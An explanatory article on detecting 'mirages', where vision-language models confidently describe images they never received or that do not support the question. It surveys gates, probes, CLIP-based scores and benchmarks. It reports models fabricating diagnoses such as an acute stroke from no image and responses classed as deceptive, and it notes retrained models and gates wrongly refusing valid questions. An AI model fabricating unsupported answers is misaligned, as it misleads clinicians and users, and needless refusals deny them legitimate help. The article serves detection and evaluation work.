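# Detecting unsupported answers in vision-language models before they are generated

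## What the gate decides and why models need one

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and generates text. People use VLMs to ask about photographs, scanned documents and medical scans. A VLM often produces a fluent answer even when the image lacks the evidence needed to answer the question, or when there is no image. A gate is a component that inspects the image and the question and decides whether the system may answer. If not, the system abstains or passes the case to a person.

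Suppose a clinician uploads a chest X-ray, but the upload fails without an error message and the model receives only the typed question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recreated this input in *Mirage* by asking models about images without attaching any. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 returned a report in the usual radiology format, with clear lungs, a heart of normal size and no acute abnormality. Gemini-3-Pro, asked to check an MRI scan for infarction, described a large bright area in the left side of the brain and diagnosed an acute stroke.

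Asadi and colleagues call it a mirage when a model describes, without expressing doubt, an image it never received. Later papers extend the word to answers about blank or irrelevant images. Hallucination, in their usage, means adding false details to a real input. A mirage need not contain a false statement. If a patient's X-ray fails to upload and the model reports clear lungs, the report may well be correct.

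### How often it happens

To measure the rate, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from radiology to licence plates, and sent them to models without images. GPT-5 judged the replies and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. On average across categories, the models described unseen details in over 60% of cases. When the prompt told them to base statements on the visual evidence, as is common in evaluations, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. In a separate test, Gemini-3-Pro diagnosed nonexistent medical images 200 times in each of five specialties. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the common answers.

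Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images left out. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. That figure somewhat overstates how much the models could answer from the text alone, because the researchers did not subtract the accuracy expected from chance. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions in their version, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Even so, a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model used the picture.

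Developers can reduce this behaviour through training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI removed inputs from training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. On CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all images removed, OpenAI classed 9% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, against 87% for its predecessor o3. Phantom-0 uses different questions and grading, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they show how much the rate depends on the test.

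Newer models still answer many questions that their images don't support. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs on a set in which three quarters of the inputs were blank or mismatched images. They count mirages as a share of all inputs, so a model that never declines scores 75%. GPT-5.4 scored 72.6%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest score, 57.3%. Dividing by 75% shows that GPT-5.4 answered about 97% of the unsupported questions and Claude Opus 4.8 about 76%.

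### Why training leaves the gap open

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the standard training objective. Training minimises the average of −log p(A | Q, V), where A is the correct answer, Q the question and V the image. The best possible model that reads the image reaches a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty left in the answer once both inputs are known. The best model that ignores the image reaches H(A | Q). The difference between them is

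H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds once the question is known. Where the wording of a question nearly settles the answer, that quantity is small. Take a yes/no question whose answer is "no" 99 times in 100: a model that reads the image perfectly gains only 0.08 bits over one that always bets on the usual answer, against a full bit when the two answers are equally common. Training then has little reason to prefer the model that looks.

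Ahmed and colleagues' second point is that ordinary training data pair each question with its proper image, so the loss does not constrain the output when the image is missing or wrong. They suggest that the model then answers as if it had received the most likely image for that question. This mechanism is a supposition, but it fits the pathology-heavy diagnoses, since images tend to enter medical collections because they show something abnormal.

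Their remedy adds blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer. Across 15 combinations of model and random seed, it cut the share of unsupported inputs that produced a mirage from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the retrained models also refused some valid images, at rates that ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four seeds of a single model. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a hospital renting a commercial model does not have. A gate outside the model does not need that access, and its operator can adjust its strictness without retraining.

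Every system should take the simpler precaution of checking that a file arrived, but this check doesn't catch a black frame or another patient's X-ray. Developers also can't rely on the model to report a missing image. Asadi and colleagues found that chat interfaces acknowledged missing images more often than programming interfaces did, but the mirages returned when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

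### From the image to the first answer token

Where a gate can intervene depends on how a VLM processes its input, such as a chest X-ray with the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes the three components that most current VLMs share.

1. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors. It cuts the X-ray into small squares and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every square has its own vector, the patch token. An encoder that takes a 224-by-224-pixel image in 14-pixel squares produces 256 of them.
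2. The projector maps the encoder's final patch tokens into vectors of the size and kind that the language model accepts.
3. The language decoder receives the projected image vectors followed by the vectors for the words of the question. Each of its layers computes a new hidden state, again a vector, for every position in that sequence. From the last position, the decoder computes probabilities for the first token of the answer.

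The order of the sequence matters for detection because the decoder uses causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions. When the image comes first, the state at the last image position contains no information about the question, so only the states at the question's positions can combine the two. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, instead keep the image out of the token sequence and give the decoder access to it through separate attention layers.

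| Where a gate reads | Information available there | What a signal can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Image | A blank or noisy picture |
| Separate image and text encoders | Image and question, encoded apart and then compared | Whether the two concern the same subject |
| The VLM's own encoder or projector | Image | The kind and quality of the picture |
| Decoder, last image position | Image, plus any text placed before it | How the decoder represents the picture |
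| Decoder, last question position | Image and question together | The state that leads to the first token |
| Finished answer | Everything above, plus the generated text | What the model claims |

A vision encoder's output alone cannot show whether an image supports a question, because the encoder never receives the question. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirage inside open VLMs and found a signal in the language decoder but none in the vision encoder or the projector. Part of that result follows from their design, because many of their comparisons used two wordings of one question with the same image, for which the encoder's output is identical. The finding leaves open whether encoder features can help detect unsupported answers when they are compared with the question.

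### Comparing an image with a question

Such a comparison needs image vectors and text vectors in one common space. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), the work of Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, provides one. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors v and t:

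cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖).

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) has a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, with (4, 3) and 0 with (−4, 3). The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling either one leaves it unchanged.

Each training step took a batch of N = 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine for every image with every text. For image i, the loss was

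−log [ exp(cos(vᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(vᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all N texts and τ is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss falls when an image lies closer to its own text than to the rest. A mirror-image term does the same for each text against all the images. Over many batches, training pulls matching pairs together and pushes the mismatched ones apart.

A gate can encode the question with the text encoder and measure its cosine similarity with the image, but the encoder's training limits what this score can show. The loss depends on how the correct text ranks against the others in the batch, so the raw cosine has no fixed meaning, and 0.3 may indicate a good match. Most mismatches in a random batch are also easy, such as a photo of a dog paired with a description of a car. Training on them does little to help an encoder distinguish between two patients' chest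 X-rays, both of which fit a question about pneumothorax. Miah and colleagues' Text-Conditioned Layer-wise Internal Alignment (TC-LIA) compares the question with patch tokens at every layer to try to get more information from the encoder.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The decoder's hidden states have no such built-in comparison, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The simplest probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. It is trained on labelled examples and learns to predict whatever distinction the labels mark.

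Whether the gate uses a cosine or a probe, it produces a score and allows an answer when the score clears a threshold. Suppose a gate scores eight image-question pairs, where a higher score means better support. The four supported pairs score 0.31, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18, and the four unsupported pairs score 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10. With the threshold at 0.20, the gate lets through three supported pairs and the unsupported pair at 0.25. Letting through that unsupported pair is a false acceptance, and the false-acceptance rate is 1 in 4. Refusing the supported pair at 0.18 is a false refusal, and the false-refusal rate is also 1 in 4. Raising the threshold to 0.26 removes the false acceptance but increases the false refusals from one to two.

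AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported pair scores above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The eight scores allow 16 such comparisons, and the supported pair scores higher in 14, for an AUROC of 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5. An operator cannot tell from a high AUROC how many valid questions the system will reject, because that depends on the threshold.

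### When the check runs

A pre-generation gate decides before the answering model produces any tokens. It can use the pixels, the output of a separate encoder, or the decoder's states at the end of the question. The last option requires the VLM to process the prompt but not to generate any text. A pre-release gate decides before the user sees the answer, though the model may already have written it. Miah and colleagues built a system that can run either way. With the encoder score alone, it works before generation. The full version also uses the VLM to classify the image, which takes a completed generation, so it protects the user but saves no computation. Skipping the VLM can save a lot of time. In their measurements, all the checks outside the VLM took about 174 milliseconds, while the VLM took 2,675.

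Post-generation detection uses the finished text as evidence. It can run before the answer is released, as a gate, or later, as an audit, when the reader may already have acted. For mirages the text is poor evidence, because a report on an absent X-ray reads like a report on a real one. Sampling several answers and looking for disagreement helps little. Miah and colleagues sampled 11 answers per question, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and reached an AUROC of only 0.606. The probes of Ben-Levi and colleagues read internal states, but they are also post-generation detectors, because the researchers fed the complete response back through the model before recording those states.

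### Missing support and wrong answers

A gate may also predict either that the image does not support an answer or that the model will answer wrongly. These predictions can differ. A VLM can misread the right patient's X-ray even when the image is clear enough to settle the question. A gate that checks support should let that request through, although the answer will be wrong. The system can also attach another patient's X-ray, and the model can reply "no pneumothorax", which happens to be true of the patient in question. The gate should stop that request because the image does not support the answer.

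Kogilathota and colleagues trained their probes on the second kind of target. A language model compared each VLM answer with the reference answer and labeled whether it contained a hallucination, and the probes learned to predict that label before the VLM generated its answer. This is useful for routing hard questions elsewhere, but a lucky guess counts as a success under such labels. Lucky guesses are common. Ahmed and colleagues found that at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image on 46% of questions across ten domains. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out test, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A probe trained on whether that model's answers were correct would accept most of them, although none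 were based on an X-ray. The labels for a support gate therefore have to come from the image and the question, regardless of the model's answer.

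## Choosing the failures to catch and building test pairs

The builder of a gate needs a definition of support in order to label image-question pairs without looking at any model's answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) defines a question as answerable if the available evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and as unanswerable if the evidence is missing or fits several competing answers equally well.

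Yes/no questions need extra care under this definition. An image supports an answer to "Is there a pneumothorax?" only if a radiologist could use it to tell whether the patient has one. A photograph of a cat shows no pneumothorax, but it doesn't support the answer "no" because it would look the same whether or not the patient had one.

### From a missing file to a misread X-ray

The pneumothorax question can go wrong in several ways, some much harder to detect than others.

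| What goes wrong | Example | What a check needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The upload failed | Whether a file arrived |
| Blank image | A black frame | The pixel values |
| Image from another domain | A photo of a restaurant menu | The general subject of the image and the question |
| Image from the same domain, wrong content | An X-ray of a hand | The body part in the image and in the question |
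| Image from the same domain, right kind of content | Another patient's chest X-ray | Whose X-ray it is |
| Right image, detail hidden or illegible | The top of the lungs is cropped off | Where the evidence should be, and whether it is visible |
| Right image, false premise | "How large is the pneumothorax?" when there is none | Whether there is a pneumothorax |
| Right image, clear evidence, wrong answer | The model overlooks a small pneumothorax | The correct answer |

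A chest X-ray from the wrong patient is a special case because the image still fits the question. A radiologist given only that X-ray and the question could answer it, but the answer would be about the wrong person. Comparing the image with the question cannot reveal the mistake, so the hospital's software has to compare the patient identifier in the image file with the one in the request.

Same-domain swaps are easier to detect when the question mentions specific content. For example, one question in Miah and colleagues' benchmark asks about a "medium density close to the anterior abdominal wall", which rules out a hand X-ray but not another patient's abdominal scan. GPT-5.4 answered "the liver" when this question was paired with an unrelated image.

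Cropped or blurred images are hard to catch for a different reason. An X-ray missing the top of the lungs is still a chest X-ray, so its similarity to the question may barely change, even though the missing area is where air often collects when the patient is upright. VLMs also have trouble with these images. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models abstained when the image or text evidence was absent but tried to make sense of degraded or contradictory evidence.

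To catch a false premise, the gate has to do much of the image analysis that the answering model would do. It can't identify "How large is the pneumothorax?" as unanswerable unless it can detect a pneumothorax. Refusal may also be the wrong response, since the X-ray supports a useful correction, that no pneumothorax is visible. An operator should decide in advance whether the gate should stop such questions or let the model correct them.

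A gate that checks relevance can't help when the model misreads clear evidence, as Miah and colleagues acknowledge of their own method. Pairs the model misreads this way still belong in the test set, labeled "supported".

### Three ways to label the data

Researchers have labelled data for detectors based on the input, whether the model succeeds, or how the image changes the response. Each choice trains the detector to predict something different.

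Miah and colleagues label each image-question pair by its inputs. A pair is related if the image came with the question in the source dataset, and unrelated if they swapped in a different image. These labels take almost no effort to make and don't depend on any VLM. A gate trained on them learns to predict whether an image and a question belong together in the dataset. This usually matches whether the image supports an answer, but not when a swapped-in image happens to contain the evidence or the original image lacks it.

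Kogilathota and colleagues label examples by outcome, according to whether the model's answer contained a hallucination. They took 10,000 examples from six benchmarks, and about two thirds were yes/no questions. The same pair can have opposite labels for two models, so a probe trained this way learns which inputs a particular model tends to get wrong. Yes/no questions make the problem of lucky guesses worse. If a model guesses at random on pairs with no evidence, about half of them will get the same label as well-supported ones.

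Ben-Levi and colleagues label by comparison. They ran each question with its image and again without it, then sorted the with-image responses as follows:

- The response is mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer and the cosine similarity between their word counts is above 0.7.
- It is non-mirage-like if the model, when it had no image, expressed uncertainty because of that or stated that it couldn't answer.
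- It is ambiguous if the model made up an answer without the image but gave a different answer, or a differently worded one, with it. The image may have informed the second answer or merely triggered another invention, so the researchers left these cases out of the probe data.

The similarity test depends heavily on wording. "No pneumothorax is seen" and "No pneumothorax is visible" have four words each and share three, so their cosine is 3/(√4 × √4) = 0.75, and the response counts as mirage-like. "No, both lungs look clear" shares only the word "no" with the first sentence, so the cosine is 1/(√4 × √5), or about 0.22, and the case becomes ambiguous even though the answer is the same.

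Ben-Levi and colleagues call the label a behavioural proxy, and it can be wrong in both directions. A model may read the X-ray correctly and still get the mirage label because it would have given the same answer without the image. The non-mirage label depends only on the response without the image, so it doesn't show that the model used the image when it had one. The method also needs a model that sometimes responds that the image is missing. GLM-4.6-flash did so too rarely on three of the four benchmarks, so the researchers dropped it from their main results.

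Three cases of the pneumothorax question show how far the labels can diverge:

| Image and responses | By input | By outcome | By comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's X-ray, with no pneumothorax. The model answers "No pneumothorax is seen" with and without the image. | Related | Correct | Mirage-like |
| The patient's X-ray, with a small pneumothorax. The model answers "no" with the image and "yes" without it. | Related | Hallucination | Ambiguous |
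| Another patient's X-ray. The model answers "no", which is true of the right patient. Without an image, it asks for one. | Unrelated | Correct | Non-mirage-like |

A detector trained on outcomes would miss the third case, and one trained on comparisons probably would too. Comparison labels are still useful for studying whether a model relies on its images. Input labels are the best starting point for a support gate, but people have to check whether the evidence is there.

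### The TC-LIA benchmark

Miah and colleagues built the benchmark for TC-LIA, their layer-by-layer encoder method, from ten existing datasets and treated each as a domain. Five are medical or biological, including chest images, pathology slides and microscopy. The rest cover scanned documents, infographics, text in photographs, problems from many academic disciplines, and video. Half the datasets have free-form answers and half are multiple choice.

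Each of the 4,751 questions appears in four records:

1. with its own image;
2. with a different image from the same domain;
3. with a random image from another domain;
4. with a black image of the same resolution as the original.

That gives 19,004 records, split equally among the four conditions. The researchers randomly chose 4,000 records, 100 per condition in each domain, to train the classifier that the full version of TC-LIA uses, and kept the other 15,004 for testing.

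Each question appears once with its own image and three times without it, so the wording gives no clue to the label. A classifier given only the question can therefore do no better than one that always refuses.

The same-domain condition is less certain to make questions unanswerable. Miah and colleagues compared file fingerprints, or sample numbers for videos and sets of images, to avoid accidentally pairing a question with its own image. Fingerprints can identify exact copies of a file, but not different images that also answer the question. The researchers acknowledge that some swapped images may overlap in meaning with the question, and they deliberately keep this ambiguity to make the condition hard.

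Some of these pairs may be hard only because the label is wrong. Almost any clear frontal chest X-ray can show whether the patient has a pneumothorax. If the benchmark labels a pneumothorax question and a swapped X-ray "unrelated", a gate would need to identify the patient to match that label, and the image and question don't contain that information. TC-LIA's near-chance result on swapped images from ReXVQA, the chest X-ray dataset, may therefore be due to the labels as well as the encoder.

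The "Blank/Noise" condition consists entirely of black images. Miah and colleagues define the category more broadly in the prompt that asks VLMs to classify their input, where it also includes white, grey and other uniform images as well as random pixel noise. A black image has no variation in brightness, so a simple pixel threshold catches it. Their pixel check caught every black image, and these make up a third of all the unsupported records, but this is little evidence that the check would catch an overexposed scan or a frame of static. Missing images also have no condition of their own. The system replaces them with black frames, which is sensible, but a test should confirm that the replacement works.

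None of the four conditions covers a cropped X-ray, an unreadable label or a false premise. A gate could therefore score well on the benchmark and still let through every question whose evidence is hidden.

Four domains, which contain 38% of the records, use several images or video frames per question, but the encoder receives only the first. Miah and colleagues argue that this is not a bottleneck, because their full system was more accurate on those domains than on the single-image ones. But the "related" label applies to the whole set of images or frames, and the evidence may be in a later one. High accuracy on these domains may mean that the general subject is enough to distinguish matched sets from swapped ones, even when the encoder hasn't processed the evidence.

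### What MM-UPD and UNK-VQA add

Two older benchmarks deal more carefully with the question of whether a changed pair has really become unanswerable. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, made the first, MM-UPD, from the multiple-choice questions of an existing benchmark, MMBench. It has three parts:

- In 820 questions, they removed the correct option.
- In 919, they replaced the options with those of another question.
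- In 356, they replaced the image with one that doesn't fit the question.

Only the mismatched images test a support gate directly. In the other two parts, the image still contains the evidence, but the answer options are faulty. A gate that reads only the image and the question should let those questions through, so counting them as misses would penalise correct behaviour.

Before building any of the three parts, Miyai and colleagues removed 13% of the MMBench questions because people or GPT-4 could answer them from the text alone. For the mismatched images, they also removed questions that suit almost any picture, such as "How many ..." questions, where zero is a valid count when the object is absent. They then shuffled the images and checked the resulting pairs by hand.

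Their main measure, dual accuracy, also works well for gates. A model succeeds only if it answers the normal version of a question correctly and declines the unsolvable version. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the unsolvable questions and 0% on dual accuracy. A gate that passes 90% of supported questions and stops 90% of their unsupported versions has a dual accuracy between 80% and 90%, depending on how often both errors occur on the same question.

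Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, deliberately kept their altered pairs close to the originals, because randomly swapped images are easy to spot. They made about 10,000 items from VQA v2, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, using five kinds of change:

- They replaced a noun with a related one, such as "bridge" with "tunnel", which can create a false premise. A language model filtered out questions that sounded unnatural.
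- They negated the question.
- They swapped the image for a similar one without the relevant objects. They used CLIP to find the 50 most similar images and chose among those with little overlap with the question and answer.
- They blacked out the relevant object.
- They covered the object with another part of the same image.

The similar-image swaps are an especially demanding test for TC-LIA because it uses a CLIP encoder, and Guo and colleagues used CLIP to select images that are hard to tell apart.

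To check whether each change had worked, at least three crowd workers judged whether a person could still answer the question, and the majority vote set the label. Some questions remained answerable, and 35.7% of those kept their original answer. The labels have a weakness, though, because the most common reason workers gave for calling a question unanswerable was that it was unclear, which is a fault in the question rather than a lack of visual evidence.

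A question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" would not have qualified for either benchmark, a gap that matters in medicine. Guo and colleagues excluded all yes/no questions because a negated question can often be answered with the opposite word. Miyai and colleagues excluded questions about whether something is present from their mismatched-image set.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks come closer to the missing conditions. Madhusudhan and colleagues built MM-AQA from 2,079 exam and document questions, about half of them unanswerable. They masked or cropped out the evidence, blurred or darkened images, altered numbers in documents and added captions that contradict the page. Two VLMs then tried to answer each altered question, and the researchers rejected an item if both could justify an answer. This removed 12% of the exam items and 17% of the document items. The checking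 models came from the same family as some of the models under test, so the researchers also had three people review 200 items of each type.

Without special encouragement to abstain, GPT-5 declined to answer only 4.9% of the unanswerable exam questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1.2%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the test items are still useful for a gate, which needs only each item's image, question and label.

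Editing an image can also reveal the label. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested for such shortcuts by training small classifiers on the hidden states of a frozen VLM that received only the question or only the image. On MM-UPD, the classifier predicted the label with 90% accuracy from the question and its options. Mismatched options probably explain much of this, since a reader can often spot them without the picture. On one part of another benchmark, TUBench, accuracy from the image alone was over 99%, because its creators had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. The shortcuts were much weaker in UNK-VQA, where accuracy was 54% from the text and 53% from the image.

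He and Chen then built VAD-R from unedited photographs, so that the evidence is naturally absent rather than covered by a black rectangle. A model wrote questions about each photograph, and filtering left 30,386. The researchers removed questions whose wording revealed whether they were answerable, which left 8,357, including 4,066 that were supposedly unanswerable. A second model checked those 4,066 against the photographs and confirmed only 926. The researchers added 926 answerable questions, for a total of 1,852, and labeled each unanswerable one with one or more of six kinds of missing evidence.

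More than three quarters of the supposedly unanswerable questions failed that last check, so relying on a model's first label is risky. A manual audit of 100 test examples from the finished set found 93% of the annotations accurate, so even a perfect gate could appear to make mistakes on up to 7% of similar items.

The prompt can also change what a benchmark measures. When He and Chen gave three commercial models only the image and question, the models declined 16.3% of unanswerable questions on average. Asking whether each question was answerable raised that figure to 94.9%, but the models then accepted only 68.4% of the answerable ones. Many tests similarly hint that a question may be unanswerable. For example, *Dr. No* (2026) uses UNK-VQA in a multiple-choice form with an "Unanswerable" option. Anyone who reuses such items for a gate should remove that option before giving the text to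 the gate.

Other recent datasets serve narrower purposes. *VisionTrap* (2025) adds unanswerable questions about unrealistic images and criticises earlier datasets for using questions unrelated to the image. MoHoBench has more than 12,000 free-form unanswerable questions, and its scoring includes whether a model's reason for refusing makes sense. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses those questions to study how the stated reason changes with the prompt and training. A gate's test set should also record the reason for each label, because an operator may want to ask for a sharper image in one case and the correct file in another.

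### A procedure for building the test set

No existing benchmark covers every failure in the pneumothorax example, so an operator will need to build a test set from the system's own images and questions.

1. **Collect supported pairs.** Have people confirm that each image contains the evidence for its question, and remove questions that they can answer without the image. Include cases that the VLM misreads, and label them supported.

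2. **Split by image before making any changes.** Suppose each image has five questions and a random split sends 80% of the questions to training. The chance that a test question shares its image with at least one training question is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. A classifier could then do well by recognising familiar images. Assign each image, with all its questions, to either training or testing. For medical data, split by patient, because two X-rays of one person can be nearly identical. Keep the frames of a video together, along with any paraphrases of a question.

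3. **Make unsupported twins.** Pair each question with no image, several kinds of blank or noisy image, an image from another domain and a similar image from the same domain. Take the replacement images only from the same side of the split. Otherwise an image that the gate encountered in training can return as a swap in the test.

4. **Hide evidence without leaving a clue.** Crop, blur or mask the part of the image that the question depends on. Then make the same kind of edit to an irrelevant part of the image and keep that version as a supported pair. If only unsupported images have black rectangles, the gate can learn to look for rectangles. Add some naturally poor images as well, and write false-premise questions separately.

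5. **Check the labels blind.** Show each pair to at least three people without telling them how it was made, and ask whether the image could settle the question. If a swapped image still could, relabel the pair as supported. Test wrong-patient errors separately, with the identifiers that the software will have in use.

6. **Look for shortcuts.** Train one classifier on the questions alone and another on the images alone, using the same split. On balanced data, both should stay near 50%. Leave blank images out of this check, since the image alone is supposed to give them away.

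7. **Report every condition separately.** A pooled score can hide a complete failure. If a gate stops every blank and other-domain image but no cropped ones, and the three conditions are equally common, it still catches two thirds of the unsupported pairs. Each condition also needs enough examples. With no misses in 100 independent cropped pairs, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

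## What the encoder score catches and what it misses

TC-LIA gives each image-question pair an Internal Alignment Score (IAS), and a gate allows the answer when the score is high enough. Half the score's weight is on the cosine similarity between the question and CLIP's final vector for the whole image. The other half depends on how similar the question is to the patch tokens that best match it at each layer: the average similarity in the later layers (0.25), its gain over the earlier layers (0.15) and the slope of the similarity across all 32 layers (0.10).

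Miah and colleagues tested the score without a VLM, adding only a pixel check to remove blank images. Together, the score and the check sorted 83.5% of inputs correctly into related, unrelated and blank, with a mirage rate of 7.5%. Without a gate, every VLM they tested had a mirage rate of at least 57%.

Both percentages are shares of all inputs, so they don't show how often the gate fails on each kind of input. The pixel check stops every black image, so all the mirages come from the unrelated images, which make up half the inputs. About 15% of the unrelated images get through. Nearly all the other errors are refusals of supported questions. These refusals make up about 9% of all inputs, but supported questions are only a quarter of the total, so the gate refuses roughly 35% of them. A rule that caught the black images and labeled everything else unrelated would be about 75% accurate and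 produce no mirages, but it would refuse every supported question.

### Results by type of wrong image

IAS detects images from another domain well, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.751 to 0.993 across the ten domains and averaged about 0.92. It detected swapped images from the same domain almost as well in seven domains, including documents, infographics and video, where AUROC ranged from 0.816 to 0.951. In the other three, AUROC was much closer to chance, at 0.626 for Chest VQA, 0.566 for the pathology slides of PathVQA and 0.497 for the chest X-rays of ReXVQA.

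The difference probably comes from what the questions mention. A question about an infographic usually names its topic, and another infographic is usually about something else, whereas "Is there a pneumothorax?" fits every chest X-ray. CLIP's training rarely required telling two chest X-rays apart, so it did little to make the encoder represent the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. The question also doesn't contain the answer, so even an encoder that could tell the two X-rays apart would have no basis for scoring one higher.

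Reading more layers does not solve this. Miah and colleagues found that in the three weak domains, the similarity of a swapped image rises steeply in the late layers and approaches or exceeds that of the right image. They attribute this to images in these domains sharing a narrow range of visual features. The doubtful labels on swapped X-rays may also contribute.

Some of their illustrative medical examples show how much the wording matters:

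| Subject of the question | IAS, right image | IAS, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| What a haemorrhage's dark appearance implies about its age | 0.204 | 0.070 |
| The condition in which the ventricles are enlarged | 0.273 | 0.165 |
| "What is the condition?" | 0.173 | 0.169 |
| Whether there is airspace consolidation on the left | 0.107 | 0.086 |

The right image scores higher every time, but the margin nearly disappears when the question names nothing specific. A gate also has to use one threshold for different questions. The threshold would have to be 0.107 or lower to let through the supported question about consolidation, and two of the four unrelated images would then pass too.

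Tests with easy mismatches can hide this weakness. In an early trial with 16 pairs, many of them mixing medical and everyday subjects, the plain cosine made no mistakes. Miah and colleagues rightly treated the result as a sanity check.

### Whether the intermediate layers help

The final cosine is the simplest alternative to IAS, because it can be computed for any CLIP model without access to the intermediate layers. In Miah and colleagues' ablation, the final cosine alone had an AUROC of 0.824. The late-layer average, gain and slope scored 0.750, 0.725 and 0.734 separately, and 0.798 together. The full IAS scored 0.814, so adding the layer features to the cosine made the ranking slightly worse.

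The paper reports different values for each score. IAS scores 0.825 on the 11,161 held-out records that pass the pixel check, about 0.828 on all 14,133 records that pass it, and 0.814 in the ablation. The final cosine appears as both 0.824 and 0.838. The difference between the two scores is more consistent, with the cosine ahead by about 0.010 both in the ablation and on the 14,133 records. Within individual domains, they never differ by more than 0.011.

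The scores are close partly because the layer features have little numerical effect. For a question about how a patient was positioned for a scan, IAS was 0.210 with the right image and 0.075 with an unrelated one. The final cosine accounts for 0.087 of that 0.135 gap, the late-layer average for 0.030 and the gain for 0.018. The slope accounts for less than 0.001 because its values are tiny and the formula multiplies them by only 0.10.

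Some results favour the layer features. The IAS threshold rule was 83.5% accurate with a 7.5% mirage rate, while a classifier using only the final cosine was 82.1% accurate with a 7.7% mirage rate. Most of the accuracy gain came from fewer false refusals, which fell from about 39% of supported questions to 35%.

But the two systems also made their decisions differently. The cosine result came from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, while the ablation describes the IAS rule as using thresholds adapted to each domain. Scores run higher in some domains than in others, so adapted thresholds could improve accuracy even if the layers added nothing. The ablation doesn't test the final cosine with the same thresholds, which would have shown whether the layers helped. The main results table instead describes the threshold as fixed. An operator would need to know which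 description is right, because adapting a threshold requires identifying the domain and choosing a value for it.

A cleaner test uses the full version of TC-LIA, in which a trained classifier combines the encoder features with pixel statistics, the image type and the VLM's own label for the image. With GPT-5.4 as the VLM, replacing the layer features with the final cosine reduced AUROC from 0.917 to 0.915 and accuracy from 82.1% to 81.9%, and raised the mirage rate from 13.6% to 14.3%. When the researchers repeated the comparison with five VLMs, the layer features gave a small gain each time, up to 0.010 in AUROC for Gemma3-4B.

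Those figures come from a recomputed snapshot of the data. The original row for the same classifier has the same AUROC of 0.917, but its accuracy is 86.2% and its mirage rate is 6.8%, half the recomputed rate. Based on their errors, the recomputed classifier refuses about 16% of supported questions and the original about 27%, so the two appear to strike a different balance between mirages and wrongful refusals. The recomputed mirage rate is therefore comparable only with others from the same snapshot.

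The layers seem to contain information that the fixed formula misses. Miah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the 32 layer similarities, using 2,972 labelled pairs, and it reached 0.846 on the held-out records. Adding the final cosine raised that to 0.864, compared with 0.825 for IAS on the same records.

IAS's performance also depends on how many patch tokens it averages. It uses the 10 best-matching tokens at each layer, but a search over other numbers of tokens and other boundaries between the earlier and later layers produced AUROCs as high as 0.850, above the final cosine's 0.838. The 0.850 is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 49 settings on the same data used to compare them. Using the layers is easier to justify when labelled examples are available to learn how to use them, but needing labels gives up the method's main convenience. Without labelled examples,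 the final cosine is the better place to start.

### What changing the encoder shows

Miah and colleagues also replaced CLIP with SigLIP, another pair of image and text encoders trained together. SigLIP is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as matching or not, instead of ranking the texts in a batch. On the records that pass the pixel check, SigLIP's final cosine had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.838 for CLIP's. On the full benchmark, with the pixel check included, SigLIP reached 0.908 and IAS reached 0.880. A better encoder therefore improved detection more than CLIP's intermediate layers did. The researchers do not claim that TC-LIA has the best AUROC of any single score.

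The paper describes SigLIP's advantage as concentrated on images from other domains, but the reported gain is larger on the harder same-domain images. AUROC rises from 0.740 to 0.790 on same-domain images and from 0.905 to 0.938 on images from other domains.

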